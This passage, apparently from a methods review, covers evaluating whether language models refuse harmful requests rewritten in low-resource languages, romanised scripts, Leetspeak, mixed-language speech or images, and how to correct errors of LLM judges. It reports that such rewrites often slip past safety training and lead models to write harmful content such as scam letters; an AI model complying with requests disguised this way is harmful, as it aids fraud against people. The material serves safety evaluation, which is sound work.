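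This test is circular for measuring how often models refuse requests they understand, because it counts every refusal as understanding. Qwen3-4B refused 5% of the Arabizi requests and gave on-topic answers to 0.5%. By this test, it understood 5.5% of the requests and refused about nine-tenths of those, which makes it look very safe. On a multiple-choice test, however, it could identify the meaning of 78.5%. If that figure is right, it refused at most about 6% of the requests whose meaning it could identify.

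A refusal is also poor evidence that a model understood the request. SALMONN, one of the audio models Ceccatelli and colleagues tested, refused 61.8% of *harmless* requests in single-language speech. When a model refuses this often, its refusal of a harmful request could be a response to the harm, to a single alarming word or to noise.

### Asking for a summary

A separate test avoids the circularity. Nawal and colleagues showed each model the translated request and told it to summarise the request in one English sentence and say whether it was harmful, without carrying it out or refusing it. GPT-4o then compared the summary with the original English. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, 48.4% of those in Haitian Creole and 10.0% of those in Igbo.

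A bad translation would also make a model fail this test. Limiting the Igbo requests to those that passed the strictest translation checks raised recovery only from 10.0% to 14.2%, so translation errors don't explain most of the failures.

The test has other weaknesses. A model may understand Igbo but fail to produce a summary in the required form. The researchers left out responses without a readable summary, which removed between 49 and 114 of the small models' 1,184 responses in each language. If those responses came mostly from requests the models hadn't understood, the reported recovery rates are too high.

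The judge's instructions matter more. GPT-4o had to accept a summary that named the right goal, target and topic "even if softened, made safe, or reworded". For a request to write a scam letter to pensioners, the summary "write a letter asking pensioners for money" could pass even though it omits the scam. Zhou and colleagues set a stricter task, asking Gemini to recover the request phrase and the harmful operation separately. It got both right for 70.4% of 2,693 prompts.

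### Multiple choice with rotated options

Bin Safi's multiple-choice test gives the model a rewritten request and four possible meanings, labelled A to D, and the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each letter. Because the model writes no response, it can't refuse, and no judge has to interpret its words.

Small models often favour one answer letter regardless of the content. Gemma-3-1B chose B for only 2 of 180 questions, although the right answers were spread evenly. Asking each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, corrects for this because a model that always picks the same letter then scores exactly 25%. The wrong options were the requests with the most similar wording, so that a model couldn't find the answer by recognising a single word.

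A model must also be able to handle the question format. In a control version, one option was an exact copy of the text above it, and a model was excluded for a script if it picked the copy less than nine times out of ten. This removed 6 of the 18 combinations of model and script. In each of the remaining 12, the model identified more requests than it answered or refused, by 22.0 to 80.5 points.

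The options themselves can help the model, since an Arabizi word sounds like its Arabic spelling and a model might match the two without knowing what either means. Replacing the Arabic options with English ones lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 78.5% to 56.5%. Guessing inflates both scores. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its score is

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

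so *k* = (score − 0.25)/0.75. On that assumption Qwen3-4B knew about 71% of the answers with Arabic options and 42% with English ones. Even 42% is far more than the 4% it answered or refused among the 50 requests used for this test.

Models often identified a request's meaning when asked but didn't use it when responding. Across the valid combinations, they refused only 18.0% of the harmful requests they had identified and 8.1% of those they hadn't. An evaluator who counted refusals only among requests that passed this comprehension test would report that models fail to refuse 82% of the requests they understand. Much of that 82% would be off-topic text, so a comprehension test can't replace the four outcomes.

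Bin Safi also tested whether making models use the meaning would restore refusals. Five models first rewrote each request in its ordinary script and then received their own version as a new request. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. Gemma-3-4B refused 34% of the original ITRANS requests, 86% of its own rewritten versions, and 100% of the requests in correct Devanagari.

Gains were much smaller in Arabizi, where the models' rewriting was less accurate. In one Leetspeak case, refusals fell from 74% to 42% because Llama-3.2-3B rewrote the requests badly. In the combinations that improved, the model evidently had the safety behaviour but hadn't connected the unusual spelling with a request it could have recognised.

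### Harmless requests as a control

Benign controls also test comprehension. If a model carries out harmless requests less often after the same conversion, the conversion has probably made requests harder to understand. Ceccatelli and colleagues included such a control in SpeechJBB, whose recordings use either one language or a mixture of two. The table gives the averages for nine models, in per cent.

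| Speech | Harmful: refused | Harmful: off-topic | Harmful: complied | Harmless: refused | Harmless: off-topic | Harmless: complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.54 | 2.00 | 16.39 | 24.6 | 4.6 | 70.9 |
| English and another language | 79.32 | 3.67 | 17.01 | 24.8 | 7.4 | 67.6 |
| Two languages, neither English | 69.76 | 9.28 | 20.92 | 27.3 | 16.7 | 55.7 |

When speech changed from single-language to mixed non-English, compliance with harmless requests fell by 15.2 points. Most of that drop came from off-topic responses, and less than 3 points came from refusals. Compliance with harmful requests rose by 4.5 points, with increases in eight of the nine models.

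The control also helps explain the one exception, SALMONN. With mixed speech, its rate of harmful compliance fell from 24.8% to 10.7% and its refusals rose. The share of harmless requests it carried out also fell, from 27.6% to 12.7%, so it became less helpful overall rather than safer.

A benign control can detect poor comprehension only if the model has to understand the request to succeed. Nawal and colleagues gave models a web address with a harmless request to summarise the page, then recorded whether they opened it. The small models opened it for 93.7% of the Igbo requests, although they could identify the goal of only 10.0% of the harmful Igbo ones. Even when a model can't understand the request, the web address strongly suggests that the user wants the page opened. The control served its intended purpose of checking whether models open pages more readily in other languages, but it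 wouldn't detect poor comprehension.

Counting only refusals also makes it hard to tell a format effect from a failure to understand. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, compared refusals by three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili and Khmer. Refusals of harmless requests stayed low, at 9.8% in the low-resource group. Aziz et al. conclude that models often answer harmful requests in these languages while still answering harmless ones. But an off-topic reply also counts as a non-refusal, so a model that understood neither kind of request could produce the same pattern.

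Even a good control measures how well the model understands harmless requests, so it gives an average for the format and can't identify which harmful requests the model misread. The control also needs to be large. Zhou and colleagues had only 50 harmless requests, and their estimates of the effect of moving the translated part ranged from −8.0 to +6.0 points, none distinguishable from zero.

### Understanding the task but missing the harm

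Ceccatelli and colleagues conclude from their control that harmful compliance rose because safety training failed, not because the model misunderstood the requests. A model that doesn't understand a request goes off topic instead of complying, they argue, so poorer comprehension alone should have lowered harmful compliance.

This is a good argument against the possibility that the model misunderstood the whole request, but it fails if the model can understand the task without recognizing the harm. Suppose a user asks in mixed German and Italian for a fake tax letter to pensioners, and the model understands everything except "fake". It may then write a polite, convincing demand for payment that a swindler could use unchanged.

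An invented example shows that this could produce the whole pattern. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in a single language, fully understands 95 and misses 5 completely. It complies with 20% of the 95, giving 19 harmful answers. In mixed speech, it fully understands 70, grasps the task but not the harm in 15, and misses 15 completely. If it complies with 20% of the 70 and gives usable answers to 10 of the 15 whose harm it missed, it gives 24 harmful answers. Harmful answers rose as comprehension got worse, even though the model still complied with 20% of the requests it recognised as harmful.

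Ceccatelli and colleagues' second experiment makes this explanation plausible. When they added meaningless invented words to the recordings, average refusals fell from 76.2% to as low as 63.4%, and harmful compliance rose from 18.4% to as high as 24.6%. They suggest that the models no longer recognised the safety-critical terms but still understood enough context to comply. The same partial understanding could occur when the terms are in an unexpected language.

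Their other comprehension tests don't rule out a failure to understand mixed speech. Voxtral complied with nearly half of the harmful requests even though it answered 72.9% of spoken maths problems correctly and assigned 73.0% of spoken sentences to the right topic out of seven. But these comprehension tests used one language at a time, so they don't measure how well Voxtral understood mixed speech. Recognising that a sentence is about health is also much easier than noticing that it asks for something dangerous.

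Some of the 4.5-point rise may come from removing English rather than from mixing languages. A fifth of the single-language recordings are in English, which usually drew the fewest harmful answers, while the mixed non-English recordings contain no English.

Models' internal activity suggests that they sometimes detect harm in prompts they don't refuse. Aziz and colleagues took the difference between a model's average internal activity for harmful and for harmless prompts in high-resource languages, and used it to score prompts in other languages. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. This was often true even in languages where the model seldom refused. However, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, and artificially strengthening the signal restored many refusals.

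This fits a model that registers harm too weakly to act on it, which is somewhere between missing the harm and ignoring it. The result comes from typed text in text models, so it may not carry over to speech. The model also may not use a signal that an outside classifier can detect.

Behavioural tests could help show whether a model understood that a request was harmful. Nawal and colleagues asked models for a harm label as well as a summary of each request. When the small models recovered a request's goal, they also recognised the harm 67.0% of the time in English and 57.9% in Swahili. The figure for Igbo was 71.7%, but the models recovered the goal of only a tenth of the Igbo requests, and those were probably the easiest to understand. A multiple-choice test could measure this directly if one wrong option were the same task with the harm removed, such as an ordinary tax letter. The wrong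 options in Bin Safi's test were different requests with similar wording, so a model could choose correctly without noticing exactly what made a request harmful.

### Fewer harmful answers without more refusals

Nawal and colleagues' October 2026 study shows the first kind of distortion in an evaluation that recorded the other outcomes. Each of its 296 harmful requests came with the address of a web page containing material that would help. The model decided whether to open the page and then answered. In this part of the study, the pages were always in English. The table gives percentages of the answers written after opening a page. The lower-resource languages are Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Goal recovery comes from the separate summary test.

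| Models | Request language | Goal recovered | Harmful answer | Refusal | Failed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with 3–14 billion parameters | English | 99.0 | 64.3 | 25.7 | 8.2 |
| Four with 3–14 billion parameters | Lower-resource | 32.0 | 52.7 | 24.1 | 22.0 |
| Four commercial models | English | 99.8 | 46.5 | 47.9 | 3.2 |
| Four commercial models | Lower-resource | 87.6 | 60.7 | 32.4 | 5.1 |

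The small models' harmful answers fell by almost 12 points, but they were replaced by failed answers rather than refusals, so the drop doesn't show an improvement in safety. The commercial models, which understood most requests in every language, refused less and gave more harmful answers. The refusal and failure rates are estimates from an automated audit that no human checked, so small differences between them mean little.

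Language also changed which requests reached the second stage. The small models opened the page for 61.7% of the English requests and 92.1% of those in the lower-resource languages. The fall in harmful answers shown in the table applies only to requests for which the model had already opened the page. When all requests are counted and the same requests are compared across languages, the rate of harmful answers instead rises by 8.6 points in Swahili and 7.3 in Haitian Creole, with smaller and uncertain rises in Igbo and Lao.

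The researchers then linked each harmful answer to the summary test for the same request. They left out copyright requests, where the harm is reproducing protected text. When the small models had understood the translated request, their rate of harmful answers rose from 67.9% in English to 71.0% in the lower-resource languages. When they hadn't, it fell from 63.8% to 53.7%. This supports the view that incomprehension caused the fall, but only with copyright excluded. With it included, the rate also fell for understood requests, from 79.8% to 69.4%.

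More than half of the requests that small models failed to understand still led to harmful answers. The English page supplied the harmful material, so a model could pass it on without fully understanding the request, though doing harm usually requires that understanding. The summary test also ran separately, so a model may have understood some requests in one run but not in the other. An evaluator who discards misunderstood requests would lose real harmful answers.

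### The conditional rate

Discarding them is nevertheless a common way to remove comprehension failures from a comparison. The result is a conditional rate:

conditional harmful-compliance rate = (requests understood and answered harmfully) / (requests understood)

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is among the papers that report this rate, which describes how a model treats the requests it understands in one format. The rate is harder to compare between formats, because the format affects which requests the model understands. Each format's rate then covers a different set of requests, so the comparison no longer holds the content fixed.

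Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 harmful requests, each both as typed text and as an image. The model understands all of them as text and gives harmful answers to 100. It understands 600 of them as images and gives harmful answers to 90 of those and none of the other 400. Of the 100 requests it answered harmfully as text, 90 are among the 600 it understands as images.

| Requests counted | Text | Image | Gap in points |
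|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | −1 |
| Those understood in each format | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 90 of 600 (15%) | +5 |
| The same 600 in both formats | 90 of 600 (15%) | 90 of 600 (15%) | 0 |

Images look slightly safer than text in the first row, clearly more dangerous in the second and no different in the third. All three rows are calculated correctly, and users who send these images do get slightly fewer harmful answers. The 5-point gap in the second row arises because the 600 readable requests were more likely to draw harmful answers even as text. In that format, the model gave harmful answers to 15% of them, compared with 2.5% (10) of the other 400. That could happen if the readable requests were short and vague while the unreadable ones were long, detailed and obviously criminal.

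The conditional rates alone can't show this. If the 100 harmful answers to text had been spread evenly across the requests, 60 would have fallen among the 600 readable ones, a text rate of 10%. The gap on the same requests would then have been 5 points, as the conditional rates suggested. An evaluator therefore needs results for each request, and should compare the text results for requests the model could read as images with those for requests it couldn't. A difference as large as 15% against 2.5% is a sign that the two sets of requests aren't alike.

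Restricting both formats to the same 600 requests is a fair comparison of those requests, but it can't be extended to all 1,000. Nobody knows what the model would have done with the other 400 if it had been able to read them. If it had answered none harmfully, the image rate for the whole set would have been 90 in 1,000, or 9%. If it had answered all of them harmfully, it would have been 490 in 1,000, or 49%. With *H* harmful answers among the understood requests, *M* misunderstood requests and *N* requests in total, the limits are

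*H*/*N* ≤ rate if everything were understood ≤ (*H* + *M*)/*N*

provided that the results for the understood requests stay the same. The gap from text could thus be anything from −1 to +39 points. Assuming that the 400 would behave as they did in text gives a gap of zero, but that assumes away the effect the evaluator set out to measure.

Making the images easier to read would narrow these limits, but adding more requests of the same kind wouldn't, because the model would still misread the same share. If larger type raised the number understood to 980, and 98 of those got harmful answers, the limits would be 9.8% and 11.8%. When the requests can't be made easier to understand, as with a language the model barely knows, the evaluator can report the outcomes for all requests, the share understood in each format and the gap among requests understood in both.

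Zhou and colleagues made the last of these comparisons for Gemini, using only requests for which the model had restated both versions correctly. Before this restriction, the difference in refusals between translating the request phrase and translating the harmful operation was 5.3 points in both Spanish and Chinese. In Spanish, it fell to 4.6 points on the remaining 130 requests (95% interval 0.8 to 9.0). In Chinese, it rose to 6.0 points on the remaining 133 (95% interval 1.6 to 10.9).

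Misunderstanding therefore doesn't seem to account for those differences, but the researchers treat the result only as a check on their main analysis. They note that translation affects comprehension, so limiting the comparison to requests that Gemini could restate changes the population of requests being compared. In their pilot, where the versions had unequal numbers of translated phrases, the same restriction roughly halved an effect on harmful answers, from 7.2 to 3.8 points. Misunderstood requests may have produced about half of the original effect, or the requests that Gemini could restate may have been less sensitive to translation.

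## Checking and correcting the model that grades the responses

A comparison across formats and languages can produce thousands of responses, so evaluators usually have a language model grade them. Using the same judge throughout doesn't cancel out its mistakes, because they can differ between formats and languages. The judge may recognise a usable scam letter in English but miss one in Swahili, or flag a clumsy but harmless Swahili answer. Evaluators can measure these errors by having people label some of the responses, then correct the reported rates of unsafe responses, but they need to do this separately for each format and language.

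### How judge errors change a gap

Suppose the judge only decides whether each response is a usable harmful answer. Let *θ* be the true harmful-compliance rate, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *c* its specificity. Harmful answers make up a share *θ* of the responses, and the judge flags a share *s* of them. Harmless responses make up the other 1 − *θ*, and the judge wrongly flags a share 1 − *c* of those. The rate it reports is therefore

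*p* = *sθ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *θ*)

which rearranges to

*p* = (1 − *c*) + (*s* + *c* − 1)*θ*

The first term is the share of responses the judge would flag if every response were harmless. The multiplier *s* + *c* − 1, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often.

If *s* and *c* are the same in two formats, the first term cancels when the evaluator subtracts one rate from the other:

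reported gap = *J* × true gap

With *s* = 0.90 and *c* = 0.98, *J* is 0.88, so true rates of 10% and 20% are measured as 10.8% and 19.6%, and the 10-point gap shrinks to 8.8 points. A weaker judge with *s* = 0.70 and *c* = 0.90 would shrink it to 6 points. Apart from chance, error rates that are the same in both conditions can't create a gap where none exists. They can reverse one only if *J* is negative, meaning the judge flags harmless responses more often than harmful ones.

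Unequal errors are more dangerous. Suppose the true rate is 10% in both English and another language, and the judge has the higher error rates only in the other language. The reported rates are

English: 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 10.8%

Other language: 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 16.0%

The judge alone creates a gap of 5.2 points. Its lower sensitivity reduces the second rate by 2 points, but its extra false alarms raise that rate by 7.2 points. Losing 8 points of specificity has a larger effect than losing 20 points of sensitivity because nine out of ten responses are harmless.

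The same errors can also reverse a gap. If the true English rate were 14%, the judge's measured rate would be 14.3%, and English would still look safer than the other language despite being 4 points worse.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show that the reported rate is too high whenever the true rate is below (1 − *c*)/[(1 − *c*) + (1 − *s*)]. This threshold is about 17% for the English judge in this example and 25% for the other language, so rare harms tend to look more common than they are.

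### Correcting the rates

Solving the equation for *θ* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*θ* = (*p* + *c* − 1)/(*s* + *c* − 1)

This gives (0.108 − 0.02)/0.88 = 10% in English and (0.16 − 0.10)/0.60 = 10% in the other language, so the false gap disappears.

Measuring *s* and *c* in every language takes a lot of human labelling, so an evaluator may be tempted to measure them only in English and use those values for every language. For the second language, the English values give an estimate of (0.16 − 0.02)/0.88, or about 15.9%.

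| | Judge's rate | Corrected separately | Corrected with English error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Other language | 16.0% | 10.0% | 15.9% |
| Gap in points | 5.2 | 0.0 | 5.9 |

The shared correction uses the same error rates for both formats, so it divides the reported gap by *J* and increases it from 5.2 to 5.9 (5.2/0.88). That would be right if equal errors had shrunk a real gap, but the correction also enlarges a gap that the judge created. With a *J* of 0.4, it would make any gap two and a half times as large.

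In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (May 2026), Fiedler tested this problem on two models rather than two formats. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged whether their reasoning led to the correct answer. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The shared correction used error rates measured only on Qwen's answers. The estimates in the last two columns used twice as many human labels, and the last column used PPI++, which is explained below.

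| Subject | True gap | Uncorrected | Shared correction | Separate corrections | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | +14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen. The judge recognised 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so checking its errors on each model separately would have clearly shown the problem with a shared correction.

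The maths result is more worrying, because the same check gave a fairly good result. The judge's *J* was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared correction turned a near-tie into a deficit of 8.9 points. An evaluator who finds no significant difference in judge error between two formats therefore can't assume that one correction will work for both.

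### When prediction-powered inference is steadier

Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections avoid this bias but can be very imprecise, as the biology interval shows. The evaluator estimates *s* and *c* from a limited number of human labels, and dividing by a small *J* magnifies any chance error in those estimates.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids the division. People label a random sample of the responses in a format, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error in that sample from its rate on the rest:

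estimate = judge's rate on the rest − (judge's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 16% of 2,000 Swahili responses as harmful. In a separate random sample of 300, it flags 17% and people find 11% harmful. The corrected estimate of the harmful rate is 16 − (17 − 11) = 10%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adjusts it by a fraction *λ* of the difference between the judge's two rates:

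estimate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate in the sample)

The evaluator chooses *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible. A good judge gets a large *λ*. A nearly useless one gets a value close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. In the example, if the judge has the error rates assumed for the other language, the best *λ* is about 0.35 and the estimate becomes 10.7%.

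The next table applies the variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) to the invented English and other-language judges. It assumes a true rate of 10%, 300 human labels and 2,000 more responses that only the judge has labelled. The figures are standard errors in percentage points, which measure how much an estimate typically varies by chance.

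| Method | English (*J* = 0.88) | Other language (*J* = 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| PPI | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PPI++ | 1.1 | 1.5 |

With the good judge, every correction is more precise than the human labels alone. With the weaker judge, Rogan-Gladen is twice as imprecise as the human labels alone, and even basic PPI is less precise than they are. Only PPI++ gains any precision from the 2,000 extra responses, and the gain is small.

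PPI and PPI++ need the human-labelled responses to come from the same population as the unlabelled ones. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen stays valid when the share of harmful answers differs between the two sets, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. An evaluator with labels from an earlier test in the same format might therefore prefer Rogan-Gladen, if the judge is good and the responses are of the same kind.

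No method reliably corrects for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but estimated its size at 14.2 points. The true gap was 4.8 points, which was outside the PPI++ interval.

### Evidence that errors differ between languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest check, run by government AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union. They gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2 translated prompts about privacy, crime, copyright and attempts to override a model's instructions. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people checked its labels in each of ten languages.

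In six languages, the judge and the people disagreed on more than 5% of the responses: 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, and between 6.7% and 8.9% in Farsi, French and Korean.

Japanese had the most disagreement, and Kiswahili was among the four languages at or below 5%, so the amount of training data in a language doesn't predict judge error well. Cantonese was also in that group, but it was tested without the override prompts, which caused the most disagreement in every other non-English language.

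The judge and the people disagreed most often about responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content anyway, which the judge tended to accept. This can make sensitivity differ between formats even if the judge treats each type of answer consistently. Suppose it catches 95% of blunt harmful answers but only 60% of those that open with a warning. If warnings appear in 20% of the harmful English answers and 60% of the harmful Telugu ones, its sensitivity is 88% in English and 74% in Telugu. Speech or images could have the same effect by changing how models phrase their answers, even if every answer is in English.

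A disagreement rate isn't enough to correct a result, because it is the sum of missed harmful answers and false alarms, while the error in the reported rate of harmful answers depends on the difference between them. With 18.9% disagreement in Japanese, the reported rate could be correct or off by almost 19 points in either direction.

Human labels vary too. Vij and colleagues had few annotators for most languages, and some annotators changed their minds when they read a prompt again. The Cantonese team judged responses under Canadian law. The copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems has expired in Canada, so the team no longer counted a request to copy one as harmful. Annotators in another country might have labelled the same response differently.

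Akinode and colleagues checked TukaBench, their test in African languages, in more detail. Three native speakers per language labelled five models' responses to the same 50 prompts as refused, harmful or off-topic. The researchers compared the majority label with the labels from three judges. The table shows the percentage agreement.

| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
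| Swahili | 79.8 | 75.3 | 72.0 |
| Hausa | 69.5 | 75.7 | 73.6 |
| Chichewa | 66.1 | 71.2 | 67.6 |
| Yorùbá | 60.6 | 67.3 | 69.0 |
| Igbo | 57.8 | 64.7 | 67.1 |
| Amharic | 57.0 | 62.6 | 60.1 |

GPT-4.1, the judge for the main results, agreed with people 23 points more often in Swahili than in Amharic. The other two judges varied less between languages. Agreement was lowest in Amharic for all three judges, and people also found Amharic responses the hardest to label. The three annotators each chose a different label for 36 of the 250 Amharic responses, compared with 4 in Igbo. The agreement figures exclude these responses, so they probably overstate how well the judges match people, especially in Amharic.

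Agreement also depended on which model wrote the response. In Igbo, GPT-4.1 matched the human label for 44.9% of GPT-4o's responses and 72.3% of GPT-5.2's. Each figure comes from at most 50 responses, so neither is precise. Still, a gap this large suggests that a study comparing several models may need more than one correction per language.

These percentages are limited evidence about harmful-compliance rates. If a judge confuses refusals with off-topic responses, agreement falls but the harmful rate does not change. The annotators also saw the English version of each request, which GPT-4.1 did not, and this may explain some of the disagreement. There is no equivalent figure for English, so the table compares the African languages only with one another.

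A judge can also change its verdict when only the language of a response changes. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated requests and GPT-4o-mini's responses into five languages and had six judges label every version. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled a Hindi response unsafe because it lacked a warning, but labelled the English original safe even though it lacked one too. Some changes may come from faulty translations, and because the study has no human labels, it can't determine which verdict is right.

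### Evidence of steady judges, and what agreement hides

Some judges are much steadier. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, all six were consistent across languages when deciding whether a response refused an openly harmful request, such as one about violence. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 for refusal, but from 0.37 to 0.80 for the broader question of whether the response was safe.

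Judges that also look at images can be consistent across languages too. In *Lost in Translation: Do LVLM Judges Generalize Across Languages?*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues gave judges an image, a question and two answers, and asked which answer was better. They repeated this in 25 languages. GPT-5 chose correctly between 80.6% and 82.5% of the time in every language, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranged from 51.9% in Kazakh to 58.7% in Greek. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged only 40.8% and did no better in English. Unreadable verdicts counted as wrong, which may be why Gemini scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

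This is good evidence that a strong judge can handle many languages about equally well on ordinary questions. But choosing the better description of a photograph is a different task from recognising when a response gives usable help with something harmful, and a judge that is equally accurate across languages can make different kinds of error in each.

High agreement with human labels can also be misleading when harmful responses are rare. Suppose people label 20 of 1,000 responses as harmful. A judge that labels every response harmless matches the human labels 98% of the time, but its sensitivity is zero. A judge that detects 10 of the 20 harmful responses and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones also matches 98% of the time, but its sensitivity is 50%.

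Measures that correct for chance can distinguish these judges. Cohen's kappa, which uses the same scale as alpha, is 0 for the first and 0.49 for the second. But these measures become unstable when one label almost disappears. On requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, the judge Gemma had 99.89% agreement across languages on refusal and an alpha of 0.00. A single differing label among the 1,800 responses would produce both figures, so there were too few refusals to tell whether Gemma is a consistent judge. Reporting how many harmful answers people found in each format, and how many of those the judge caught, is more informative.

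A judge that agrees with people on one kind of response may not agree with them on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested safety judges on outputs from different models and attack methods, using more than 6,000 human labels. Judges that had agreed well with people in earlier validation often did little better than chance. The test set was hard because another judge had already flagged every response in it, so accuracy on ordinary responses may be much higher. Even so, a judge validated on fluent English answers needs a new check before it grades the broken or mixed-language text that some formats produce.

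### What changes when the judge changes

Running a second judge is an easy way to test whether a result depends on the first. Zhou and colleagues used judges from two vendors in their experiment on translating one part of a request. The largest effect in the study, Mistral's 13.7-point difference in Spanish, was still 12.1 points under the second judge.

Changing the judge can shift the measured rates a lot while barely changing the gap between them. Suppose the true rates in two formats are 5% and 15%. A strict judge with *s* = 0.90 and *c* = 0.99 gives rates of 5.5% and 14.4%. A judge that flags more freely, with *s* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.88, gives 16.2% and 24.5%. The first rate triples, but the gap only falls from 8.9 to 8.3 points, because the extra false alarms raise both rates by similar amounts. An evaluator who cares about the absolute rate still needs to know which judge is more accurate.

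In the pilot, Zhou and colleagues' results for harmful answers were less stable. Among requests with unequal numbers of translated phrases, Gemini's gap fell from 13.2 points under the main judge to 9.4 under the second. The second judge also found no gap where the numbers were equal. These figures counted a request as harmful if either of two responses was harmful. The choice of response changed the result more than the choice of judge did. With the main judge and only one response counted per request, the 13.2-point gap became 5.7 points using the first response and 11.3 using the second.

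Two judges can also make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't replace human labels. After collecting their results, Zhou and colleagues checked 185 responses against human labels and found that both judges agreed with people more often on refusals than on harmful answers. A study's results about refusals can therefore be more trustworthy than its results about harmful compliance.

### What to give the judge

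The judge needs the user's request to label a response as harmful. If it receives only the Amharic version, it may misread the request as well as the response. Giving it the English seed request instead prevents it from misreading the request, and lets it grade the responses to every version of a request against the same text. This works only if the evaluator has already checked that the variants match their seeds, since the judge would otherwise grade the response against a request the model never received.

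When a request is split between an image and typed text, the judge's input should include either the picture or a written description that people have checked, because text such as "Write a letter asking these people to pay" means little on its own. A description avoids errors in reading the image, but it may make the harmful purpose more explicit than the picture does. If a description is used, it should be the same for every version of the request. When an image contains only the words of a request, the seed text is enough, and leaving out the image prevents the format from affecting the judge's grade.

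Evaluators can also translate every response into English before grading it. This helps when the judge handles the original language poorly, but translation software may turn garbled text into sensible advice or soften a harmful detail. A good check is to grade a sample with and without translation and ask native speakers about the responses whose labels change. If the judge grades the originals instead, the language of its instructions could affect its grades. Vij and colleagues recommend testing instructions in different languages and wordings before choosing one.

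Using a judge from a different vendor than the tested model's reduces the risk that the judge will favour familiar writing. Vij and colleagues chose a judge from a separate model family for this reason, but Akinode and colleagues' results don't show a consistent vendor effect. GPT-4.1 agreed with people less often than the other two judges did on GPT-4o's responses, but about as often on GPT-5.2's. Evaluators should avoid changing judges between formats, since judges make different errors.

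The rubric has to settle the common borderline cases in advance, including a warning followed by harmful steps, an answer too vague to use, and dangerous-sounding instructions that wouldn't work. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted any attempt to comply as harmful, even if the instructions were wrong. That rule is reasonable for measuring willingness, but a grader's error rates measured under it can't be used to correct a harmful-response rate that counts only usable answers. The rubric also needs to separate the four outcomes so that gibberish isn't counted as a refusal.

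### Choosing responses for people to label

People should label a sample of responses from every format, using the same rubric as the judge. The simplest method is to sample at random within each format, but this finds few harmful responses. If 10% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 300 contains only about 30 harmful ones. If the judge flags 21 of those 30, its estimated sensitivity is 70%, give or take 16 points.

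Labelling a larger share of the flagged responses than of the others finds more harmful ones, but the evaluator then has to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose the judge with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity grades 2,000 responses and flags 320. People then label half of the flagged responses and a twelfth of the others.

| Judge's label | All responses | Labelled by people | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in total |
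|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 320 | 160 | 70 | 140 |
| Harmless | 1,680 | 140 | 5 | 60 |
| Total | 2,000 | 300 | 75 | 200 |

Each flagged response in the sample represents 2 responses, and each unflagged one represents 12. The weighted count of harmful responses is 200, or 10% of all responses. The judge flagged 140 of them, so its sensitivity is 70%. Without the weights, the evaluator would find that the judge flagged 70 of 75 harmful responses and would put its sensitivity at 93%. The evaluator would also put specificity at 60% instead of 90%.

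The five missed answers strongly affect the estimate because they represent 60 such answers. If people had found eight instead, the estimated rate would be 11.8%. An evaluator who needs a precise result should therefore label more of the responses that the judge rated harmless, even though most of them will prove to be harmless.

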